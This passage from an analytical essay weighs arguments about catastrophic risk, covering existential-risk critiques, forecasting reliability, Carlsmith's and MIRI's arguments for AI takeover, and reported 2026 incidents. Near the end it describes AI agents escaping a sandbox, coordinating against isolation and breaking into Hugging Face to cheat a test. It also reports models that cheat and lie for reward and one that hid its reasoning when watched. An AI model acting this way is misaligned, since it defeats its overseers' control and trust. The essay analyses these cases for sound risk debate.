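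| The cost of the proposed measure | Steel's proportionality | High: giving up the experiment | Low for the organism, higher for its components |

Resnik's plausibility criteria help with judging the mechanism, but an ordinary safeguard can still block a plausible mechanism, which is why the third standard is separate.

The fifth standard takes the most discipline. The European judges in the Pfizer case rejected purely hypothetical risks partly because no company could ever disprove them. Physicists were able to answer the people who feared colliders because they could check the claim against the age of the stars. The *Science* article says that compelling evidence would change its conclusion, but it doesn't specify how strong an antibody response, for example, would be enough. Specifying this before anyone ran the experiments would make it harder for either side to reinterpret the results.

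Scrutiny by outsiders matters because people who want a particular answer tend to build models that produce it. Ord and colleagues observe that this can happen to a technology's advocates as well as to protesters. They propose that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show that there is a danger, and that the two teams repeatedly criticize each other's work. Outsiders still need to understand the subject, so the best reviewers of a mirror-life argument may be immunologists who neither make mirror molecules nor campaign against mirror bacteria.

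An argument can meet all eight standards and still be wrong. The standards mainly help people find its weak points, and how much weakness is tolerable depends on the last row.

### The charge that existential-risk research falls short

Existential risks are threats of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's future. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on such risks, argued that the methods for studying them were not yet fit for purpose. They aimed much of their criticism at what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they considered the most influential in the field.

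Cremer and Kemp argued that this approach confuses how likely extinction is with how bad it would be to lose a vast, technologically advanced future. They also argued that its definitions are ambiguous and that it neglects methods other risk researchers had already developed. In their view, it relies on a moral outlook that most people don't share, and some of the measures it recommends are themselves dangerous. They proposed studying the ethics of extinction separately from its causes, recruiting a more diverse group of researchers, and giving the public a say in policy.

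Their complaints concern three items on the checklist, namely the stated harm, the scrutiny and the downsides of preventive measures. The last is especially important because almost any emergency power can seem justified to people who believe the whole future is at stake. For example, a government that put every laboratory under permanent surveillance to prevent extinction might create a different disaster.

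One reply is that the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on a utopian future. Ord is among the best-known researchers in the tradition that Cremer and Kemp criticise, yet the collider paper he co-wrote counts only the 6.5 billion people then alive. It mentions that the loss of future generations may be even worse, but leaves that loss out of the calculation. This reply works well for risks as large as those the paper discusses. It works less well when someone asks for great sacrifices to reduce a minute risk, because the case may then depend on counting people who don't exist yet.

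A small group with unusual values can still be right about the facts, since whether antibodies bind to mirror proteins doesn't depend on who asks. But a group whose members all think alike is more likely to miss a mistake, as the RHIC experts did for five years, and may also overlook burdens on other people.

Cremer and Kemp wanted to democratise policy recommendations, which involve deciding what risks to accept and who should bear the burdens. Expertise in physics or immunology doesn't settle those questions. This also answers defenders who object that the public can't vote on whether a black hole evaporates. The scientists who warned about mirror life have partly accepted this by inviting governments, industry and the public to help decide what to do. WHO adds that low- and middle-income countries have particular reason to take part, because mirror bacteria could harm them disproportionately.

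## Does deep uncertainty about AI count for alarm or against it?

Immunologists can check parts of the warning about mirror life by injecting animals with mirror proteins. A warning about AI systems that outdo people at everything is harder to check, because nobody has such a system to experiment on. Some people think this ignorance is a reason to stay calm, and others think it is a reason for alarm.

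### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen argued for calm in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He wrote that nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of a radical new technology. When printing began, no one had any real idea that it would lead to both the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Yet Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would choose the printing press again.

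He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which human extinction through AI is a distant possibility, but so is any other specific future. He especially distrusts long chains of argument. Because destroying things is easier than creating them, he argues, anyone can explain how the world might end, but nobody can explain in detail how a good future would fit together. People who keep discussing the question will therefore become more pessimistic whether or not the danger is real.

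This is a useful warning about psychology, but it doesn't show that extinction is unlikely. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. If humanity dies out in 3 of them, the risk of extinction is 3%, and if it dies out in 60, the risk is 60%. Even someone who has no idea which future will happen needs to know how many of them are deadly to estimate the risk.

Cowen expected people to ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answered that nobody had the option of staying on the ground. He thought the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so a country that turned down AI would face upheaval without the benefits, which might include help against other existential risks. He also thought China might go ahead and that no international agreement was possible. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", although he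 supports AI safety research and has funded some of it.

This is the better part of Cowen's case, because it compares the risks of going ahead with the risks of refusing. But he isn't agnostic here. He predicts that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, and he can't justify that if nobody can predict the medium-term results of a radical technology.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander's summary is a little unfair to Cowen because it leaves out his argument that standing still isn't an option, but it does apply to his claim that extinction is only a distant possibility.

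Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that it was safe just because they didn't know what it was going to do. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium. Listing a hundred such possibilities wouldn't reduce the chance that they kill everyone to 1%, because the possibilities needn't be equally likely.

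People could try to start from a track record instead, but they would have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases from which to estimate the probability. Alexander offers two:

- There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed humanity, so the risk is about 0%.
- There have been about a dozen cases of a more intelligent species succeeding a less intelligent one, and each time the older species was gone afterwards, so the risk is about 100%.

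Neither class matches AI well. Australopithecines didn't design their successors, and some early species may have evolved into later ones rather than losing out to them. The list of inventions can't include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be alive to add it. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same gap in the collider argument. Alexander says that choosing between the two classes takes an argument about which features of AI matter, and people can't get that argument from uncertainty.

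Doubt about an argument lowers a very high estimate and raises a very low one, as the formula for colliders showed. The size of the change depends on the estimate people would fall back on if the argument failed. In this table, each argument about AI has an even chance of being sound.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Final estimate if they would otherwise say 1% | Final estimate if they would otherwise say 50% |
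|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 46% | 70% |
| 0.1% | About 0.6% | About 25% |

Doubt therefore counts against confidence in either direction, and the fallback needs a defence of its own.

Alexander proposes a fallback of 50% for any statement about which people are totally uncertain, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". This has the same problem as Bognar's equal probabilities. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't all have a 50% chance, because at most one of them can be true. Alexander is right that "nobody knows" doesn't justify a number near zero, but it doesn't justify 50% either. His own estimate of the risk of extinction, 33%, comes from thinking about AI rather than from the fallback.

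### Cowen's request for a model

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AI systems over people, and put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen asked on his blog, Marginal Revolution, why someone so confident had not built a formal model, as evolutionary biologists and economists do (*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, 2023).

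He suggested putting two points in it. People will keep and recommend the AI systems that please them, so AI will evolve to please us, at least for a while. People can also reward an AI for doing what they want, as employers do with staff, and stop investing in one that doesn't.

Cowen repeated the request on the podcast EconTalk. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that in about 20 years of serious discussion, nobody had produced a single model. People who worry about COVID or climate change can point to many models. Anyone can inspect the assumptions in those models, and researchers test the models against data.

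Several people responded to Cowen's challenge. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* was aimed at sceptical economists. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* used probability distributions to represent the uncertainty in an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which divides the danger into parts. One reader of the forum post about the challenge built a small simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human wishes, then rapidly become less aligned once they are better at deceiving people than people are at supervising them. The reader sent it to Cowen and reported that he agreed it was cool but not actual evidence.

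Cowen was right about that, since a simulation can produce a disaster simply because somebody assumed that deception would outpace supervision. But a model makes such assumptions easier to find. Cowen's idea about rewards also depends on an assumption, that the owner can tell whether the AI has done its job.

The lack of a tested model is as good a reason to doubt an estimate of 1% as an estimate of 80%. It also doesn't make a warning worthless. Lucy Deane correctly warned about asbestos in 1898 without a mathematical model.

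### How much uncertainty can justify by itself

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that uncertainty is enough to justify some action. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tries to assume as little as possible:

1. People will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, and there is at least a 1% chance that they will do so within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
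3. Even if AI improves slowly, people may gradually lose power over their own future.
4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or of losing that power.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precautionary measures. He doesn't specify which measures, because he is addressing people who think the subject isn't worth discussing.

One reader objected that superintelligence has far less than a 1% chance of arriving in any given decade, and that existing language models are the wrong kind of technology, since they can't work out which abilities they lack and learn them efficiently. Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade of surprising progress than in an average one. He thought no one could credibly deny that the present would rank among the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthroughs in computer science before superintelligence.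 This is a good reply, because anyone who puts the chance below 1% has to be more than 99% sure that superintelligence won't arrive this decade.

The same reader made a better objection, that researchers can't do much about the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet. To justify a measure, we need to know both how large the risk is and how much of it the measure would remove.

Invented numbers can illustrate how costly a measure Chappell's argument can support. He doesn't say how likely superintelligence would be to kill everyone, so suppose the chance is 10%. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving within a decade, the overall risk is 1 in 1,000, or 8 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Suppose also that a research programme would remove a hundredth of the risk, and that a worldwide ten-year halt to AI development would remove half of it.

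| Chance of superintelligence within ten years | Expected deaths | Deaths averted by research | Deaths averted by a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | 80,000 | 4 million |
| 50% | 400 million | 4 million | 200 million |

Research is justified in both rows. If preventing a death is worth a million dollars, a government could spend up to $80 billion on it even in the first row. The halt is harder to justify in that row. About 600 million people die in an average decade. If AI could prevent just 1% of those deaths by speeding up medicine, a halt would lead to 6 million deaths while preventing 4 million. In the second row, the halt would be a mistake only if AI could prevent a third of all deaths.

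Chappell's argument therefore supports research and inexpensive safeguards, but justifying a halt would take specific reasons to think the danger is much greater than his minimum of 1%. Counting everyone who might ever live could reverse this conclusion, but then the argument would no longer depend on the 1% figure, since a one-in-a-billion chance might be enough to justify a halt.

Some people would refuse to put a single number in the first column. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that it is often rational to have indeterminate beliefs when the evidence is this poor. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* replies that we can still reasonably expect some actions, such as starting a nuclear war, to turn out badly. The calculation also works with a range. Research passes the test at every value from 1% to 50%, while the halt may pass at only one end of that range.

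### Do the published probabilities mean anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

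Forecasters can estimate a risk from past cases, as car insurers do with the accident records of similar drivers. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

People can also use a theory to estimate a risk. Astronomers have never directly observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop.

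That leaves personal judgement, which others might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on questions such as geopolitics, spent months trying to persuade each other. They gave these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

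| Group | A quarter of the group gave this or less | Median | A quarter of the group gave this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

These figures are almost four years old, so they are mainly of historical interest. Later estimates also vary widely. Alexander gave his 33% in 2023, and cited a survey suggesting that the median AI researcher would say 5–10%. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put her figure at 15% and considered herself an optimist. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. The questions differed, so the figures don't show that the risk is rising.

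Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high estimate is a sign of commitment. These are good reasons to distrust a survey. But Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out most reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want to restrict freedom should bear the burden of proof. That view is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high.

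They also think the rules for scoring forecasts raise estimates. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%. The usual rules reward her for reporting the average, about 3.4%, although her middle estimate is 0.1%.

For making decisions, though, the average is the right number. Suppose there are 300 technologies, 100 at each level of risk. About 10 of them, or 3.4%, would end in disaster, while a regulator who planned for 0.1% would have expected fewer than one. So when people's uncertainty about a small risk covers several orders of magnitude, it counts for alarm, because the highest plausible figure largely determines the average. But someone still has to show that 10% is plausible.

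### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we can't tell from a good record whom to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that he never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

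According to the essay, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing from the scores that F is the better forecaster, using the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error, it would take around a trillion.

These figures assume that F and G forecast different events. Chance differences in question difficulty and outcomes then hide F's tiny average lead. If both forecast the same events, most of these differences cancel out, because F and G get identical scores whenever the true probability is at least 1%.

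Let ε be G's minimum, 0.01. With natural logarithms and the same events, the calculation is:

- F's average lead per forecast is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.
- The variance of that lead, a measure of how much it changes from one event to the next, is also about ε²/4.
- For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the number of forecasts must be about 1.645² × variance ÷ lead².
- That is 2.706 × 0.000025 ÷ 0.000025², or about 108,000.

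For the Brier score, the lead is about ε³/3 and the variance about ε⁴/3, so the number is 2.706 × 3 ÷ ε², or about 81,000.

| Scoring rule | Different events | Same events |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Around 100 million | About 108,000 |
| Brier | Around 1 trillion | About 81,000 |

Of the 108,000 events, only about 1,080 have a true probability below 1%. About five of those would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply about 11. With so few events, the result is approximate. The other 107,000 forecasts don't help distinguish F from G, so a tournament limited to rare events would need only roughly a thousand questions.

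Overestimates of very small risks can be detected with enough forecasts, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call them "simply empirically undetectable". If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If his forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%. Larger errors would show up after fewer forecasts.

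Their other objection is much harder to answer. Even if a forecaster did well on a thousand questions about freak storms and bank failures, nobody knows whether her skill would carry over to forecasting extinction by AI.

### Governing without agreed numbers

The law professor Matthew Tokson argues that regulators don't need reliable probabilities. They have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. He concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this would invalidate much of existing law.

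He is right that a regulator can act without an exact figure, as the Rio Declaration already implies. But he then recommends maximin, which favours regulation only if the worst outcome of regulating is less bad than the worst outcome of not regulating, and Cowen disputes that it is.

Tokson also thinks the parts of the danger have precedents even if the whole doesn't. Machines already beat people at many narrow tasks, companies and AI systems have often failed to do what the people in charge wanted, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. Someone could estimate the probability of each part and multiply the estimates.

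This helps people find where they disagree, but it may not bring them much closer together. Suppose one reader of that history puts the three parts at 20%, 10% and 1%, and another puts them at 90%, 50% and 30%. Multiplying the parts gives the first reader a risk of 0.02% and the second 13.5%, nearly 700 times as high.

Even untrustworthy probabilities can help people communicate, since people mean very different things by words such as "negligible". Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use numbers this way when they write that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would be comfortable calling techno-optimistic. Readers can infer that their limit is around 0.015%.

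Putting numbers on beliefs can also show that they are inconsistent. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI system will shut down a national phone network against its operators' orders, and says that if this happened, she would raise her estimate to one in 1,000. That scenario alone implies a risk of one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate, so she has to change at least one of the three numbers.

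Narayanan and Kapoor see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, because people can check them within a few years, but they warn that the definitions matter. When they wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. A reader objected that uncertainty also counts against their own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and a policy that suits a range of estimates should also work if the risk is high. The objection is strong, and it applies to anyone who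 uses uncertainty only against the other side.

Another reader pointed out that the probability of doom depends on what people do about it. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody deflects it. AI has no such baseline, because people make the technology and companies already try to make it controllable so that they can sell it. If a forecaster gives a low figure because she expects strict regulation, it would be a mistake to cite that figure as a reason not to regulate.

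### Talking to people who distrust the numbers

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks many of these arguments go wrong because people follow different conventions when they state a probability. He distinguishes two in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). Under "inside view norms", people report what their own model of the world implies. Under "Knightian norms", named after a term for unquantifiable uncertainty, they first adjust for flaws and gaps they can't identify in that model.

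As an example of a question that calls for the adjustment, Ngo describes someone 200 years ago trying to guess the fastest-moving science of 2023. They would have considered every science they could imagine, and probably never thought of computer science. Ngo suggests that the clearest answer in such cases gives three probabilities: that the answer is yes, that it is no, and that the model is missing something important. In practice, people often add the third probability to whichever answer they regard as the default.

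That habit can make two people with the same evidence seem to disagree widely. Suppose both, when asked whether AI will cause a catastrophe, would answer 45% yes, 5% no and 50% unknown. The one who treats safety as the default reports a 45% risk, while the one who treats catastrophe as the default adds the unknown 50% and reports 95%.

Ngo describes a conversation in which one person puts the risk from AI at 90%. The other replies that nobody can forecast something so unprecedented with that much confidence. They argue about forecasting until both are frustrated, and the second person never hears why the first is worried. Ngo says that this kept happening in his own debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gives three pieces of advice:

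- Talk about the model rather than the world. "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" is better than "we're all going to die".
- When making claims about the world, choose words that would still be accurate with more or less allowance for the unknown, such as "probably".
- When giving a number, say whether it includes that allowance.

One reader doubted that clearer wording would settle much. On this view, Cowen and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people should reason about AI as they have about other technologies, and they would still disagree if Yudkowsky said "at least 10%" instead of "over 90%". Ngo accepts that there are deep philosophical differences but thinks they often have little effect on what people should do, because the best plan is usually the one their actual models support.

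That is true when both sides are choosing which safety research to fund. It is less true when they are deciding whether to halt development, because that choice may depend on whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Another reader suggested that people who give a high number should also say when their model would fail and what they would expect to see if they were wrong. A sceptic could then look for those signs, much as Carla's neighbours could hang an air sampler under the eaves.

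## Do the specific arguments that advanced AI is dangerous meet these standards?

The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem* presents it as an essay. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the same case to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has four main premises:

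1. **Capability.** People will build AI systems that surpass them at everything important, including science and strategy.
2. **Goals.** Present methods don't let developers choose what goals such a system ends up with.
3. **Resistance.** A system with the wrong goals would try to stop people from correcting it or switching it off.
4. **Defeat.** People would lose that conflict.

MIRI concludes that extinction is the default outcome. Its research leadership puts the chance "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Whether or not that figure is right, MIRI's argument is the kind Carla makes about the roof coating, because its reasons apply to superintelligent AI and not to induction hobs.

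### The reasons behind each premise

MIRI supports the capability premise by pointing out that computers often overtake people quickly once they get close to human performance. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go and was better than any human player three days later. Leading AI companies also explicitly aim to build smarter-than-human systems, as the book's online supplement notes in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* Another page, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, says that nobody knows when they will succeed.

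The premise about goals comes from how developers make these systems. They adjust a huge set of numbers until the system's outputs score well, but the scores measure its behavior, not its goals. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sugar that now leads them to eat junk food. The comparison is imperfect because, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), people control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

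A lecture series by Paul Christiano, who helped invent a common way of training chatbots from human ratings, provides more direct evidence about goals. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This is good evidence that developers can't reliably choose a system's goals, but it doesn't show that the resulting goals will be lethal.

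MIRI uses Stockfish, a chess program, to explain why an AI system might resist human control. Stockfish changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win. Any system that can finish long and difficult tasks has to get around obstacles in a similar way. People who try to shut it down or change its goal are obstacles too, so it could resist them without having a survival instinct. Developers might avoid this by training systems to treat a shutdown order as part of the task. MIRI doubts that such training would last, and compares it to training a tiger not to eat its keeper, which doesn't make the tiger care whether the keeper lives.

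To show that people would lose, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, which would give them nearly 200 years of thinking time every week. MIRI concedes that their technology wouldn't advance 10,000 times as fast, because experiments take time. It expects them to need fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* quotes Pinker, a psychologist, as objecting that observation and experiment limit what any intelligent system can know. This is a serious objection to the idea that such a system would quickly invent unstoppable weapons, but a weaker one to the idea that it could win by hacking and persuasion, which need much less new science.

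MIRI admits that it can't predict what goals a superintelligent system would have, but argues that this uncertainty isn't reassuring, because most possible goals would lead the system to use the planet in ways that kill everyone. It compares humanity's position to drawing a lottery ticket when most tickets lose. But the share of possible goals that are deadly would give us the odds only if developers picked a goal at random. Training makes some goals far more likely than others, and we would need evidence about which ones to know the odds.

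### What happens when people multiply the premises

Carlsmith divided a similar argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He made these estimates in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so they are now mainly useful for showing how the method works.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
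|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
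| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith called the result "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. The original result is sensitive to the estimates behind it. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to about 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to about 2%.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can understate a risk, partly because other routes may lead to the same harm. The Alignment Newsletter notes that Carlsmith would add another couple of percentage points for these other routes.

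People also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the chance of a later one. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard, there is a 90% chance that AI systems will do enormous damage, and a 90% chance that people will fail to stop them. If it is easy, each chance is 10%. Averaged over both cases, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying them gives 25%. The right answer is half of 81% plus half of 1%, which is 41%. Once the reader assumes that AI systems have done enormous damage, she should conclude that AI is probably hard to control and raise her estimate that people will fail to stop them from 50% to 82%.

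Critics call this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suspected that the fallacy explained why Carlsmith's estimate was so much lower than their own. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned but put the risk above 77%. He thought it more natural to ask what has to go right for people to survive.

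Changing the question in this way can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose survival requires developers to find a way to control AI, every leading company to use it, and governments to stop everyone else. If each of these has a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance of survival is only about 34%. People tend to give moderate probabilities to each step of an argument, which makes any outcome that needs many steps look unlikely. Soares's approach can therefore bias the estimate against survival, just as Carlsmith's can bias it against catastrophe.

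Multiplying probabilities can also make a risk look too large. A trillion dollars of damage would alarm every government on Earth, which could make people less likely to lose control. If someone imagines a surprise attack and puts the chance of losing control at 40%, when the alarm would reduce it to 20%, his total is twice what it should be. Leaving out a necessary step also inflates the total, because it treats that step as certain.

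Multiplying the probabilities of MIRI's four premises gives 90% only if they average more than 97%. If each premise were 90% likely, the combined probability would be about 66%. Confidence of 97% is reasonable for a well-tested claim, but nobody has tested whether people would lose a conflict with a superintelligent machine.

### What the critics say

Some reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that it asserts conclusions it should argue for, especially about how anyone would get from today's systems to superintelligence. Defenders replied that the book is about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence, so it doesn't need to show how or when somebody would. This is a fair defence of the claim in the title but a poor defence of the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, because a halt now is worthwhile only if superintelligence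 might arrive fairly soon.

The complaint is also right about the step from goals that developers didn't choose to goals that would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares support this step mostly with analogies to evolution and other species. Carlsmith thinks comparisons between species are suggestive but far from conclusive. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

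Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk, give a rival account of the future in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when inventors find them quickly. They also argue that intelligence doesn't by itself give a system power. People decide what to connect it to, and they would expect it to do well at less important work before trusting it with anything important. Bad goals would usually show during that earlier work. They propose ordinary defences, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it and keeping a way to stop it.

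The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that bad goals would show early is that a system could behave well in unimportant work because it was waiting for more power. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on. They may be right, but their argument depends on developers solving it in time. Slow adoption also gives less protection against a system that takes access nobody gave it, and an AI company can adopt a system in its own laboratory before the rest of the economy does.

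In July 2026 the political magazine Persuasion published an essay attacking what its author saw as panic about superintelligence. The essay answered an article by Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for an international ban on the technology. The author argues that intelligence isn't a measurable quantity, that programs can't improve themselves without limit, and that it is preposterous to think they would develop their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity.

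The essay compares intelligence to beauty or virtue, which people judge subjectively. Alexander, replying to a similar argument from Pinker, says it is common sense that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will at some point surpass people in the same sense. He doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, however, because an AI system that was better than people at breaking into computers, persuasion and planning could be dangerous even if no one could say how intelligent it was.

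On self-improvement, the author correctly observes that programmers have used programs to write other programs for decades, and that nearly every process of improvement levels off. But leveling off protects people only if it happens close to human ability, and AlphaGo Zero leveled off well above human ability in Go.

The author also argues that AI has become easier to understand because anyone can read a chatbot's written reasoning. Later evidence has weakened this argument. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's model Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it.

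The essay's best argument, which Cowen also made, is that AI might help against other threats to humanity, such as pandemics, asteroids or climate change. But Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk* would leave other AI development alone, so researchers could still use specialised systems to design vaccines. The essay's argument therefore needs evidence that protecting humanity requires superintelligence in particular. Even then, we would have to weigh the chance that superintelligence saves everyone against the chance that it kills everyone.

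### The break-ins of 2026

For years this argument had little evidence from real systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found no public example of an AI system seeking power because its goals differed from its developers'. Since then several AI systems have acted outside their authorised limits on real computers.

During a security test in July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI models escaped from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to DT Next's *Loss of control*, nobody had told these agents to attack another company. They did it to cheat on the test, and they escaped through weaknesses that OpenAI's staff hadn't spotted. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary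 Cacophony* adds that the agents found ways to cooperate although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face reported the attack.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, then reviewed its own systems and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations.

These incidents bear on MIRI's premises very unequally.

| Premise | What the 2026 incidents add |
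|---|---|
| Capability | Some support. The agents found weaknesses that their developers had missed, but this is a long way from surpassing people at everything. |
| Goals | Strong support. The agents tried to do well on a test in a way that OpenAI had not wanted. |
| Resistance | Partial support. They got round barriers, but there is no sign that they fought people who were trying to correct them. |
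| Defeat | Almost none. People discovered the attack, and it did not threaten human control of anything larger than some computer systems. |

Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that it didn't involve treating people as obstacles to overcome or aiming for complete control. Those are large differences. A burglar who breaks into an office to read an exam paper has shown he is willing to break in, but not that he wants to overthrow the government. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* criticises using evidence of one thing as evidence of another, and anyone who cites attacks like this one as proof of coming extinction makes that mistake.

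The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) reports that follow-up analyses blamed the incidents on oversight and engineering flaws more than on mysterious new abilities, and that known practices such as better barriers and constant monitoring could reduce them. Those flaws probably explain how the agents got out, but not why they attacked a company once they were outside. The incidents therefore shouldn't be dismissed as just bad security.

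An example with invented numbers shows how much the attack should change a reader's mind. Suppose she is deciding between MIRI's view, which made an incident like this 90% likely by 2026, and the view that AI is a normal technology with careless developers, which made it 60% likely. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so if she gave MIRI's view a 10% chance before the attack, she should now give it about 14%. Someone who had thought AI systems never break into anything unless a person tells them to would have to change their mind much more.

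Some security experts are hopeful. Zack Korman, debating Shapira in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, expects failures like these to give people many chances to learn, fight back and, if necessary, stop development. Shapira replies that he can't see who would actually stop it. The Hugging Face attack partly supports Korman, since people survived and studied it. But his view also requires the failures to grow gradually and people to notice them, and in July the company running the test was the last to notice.

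### Why decisive evidence may come too late

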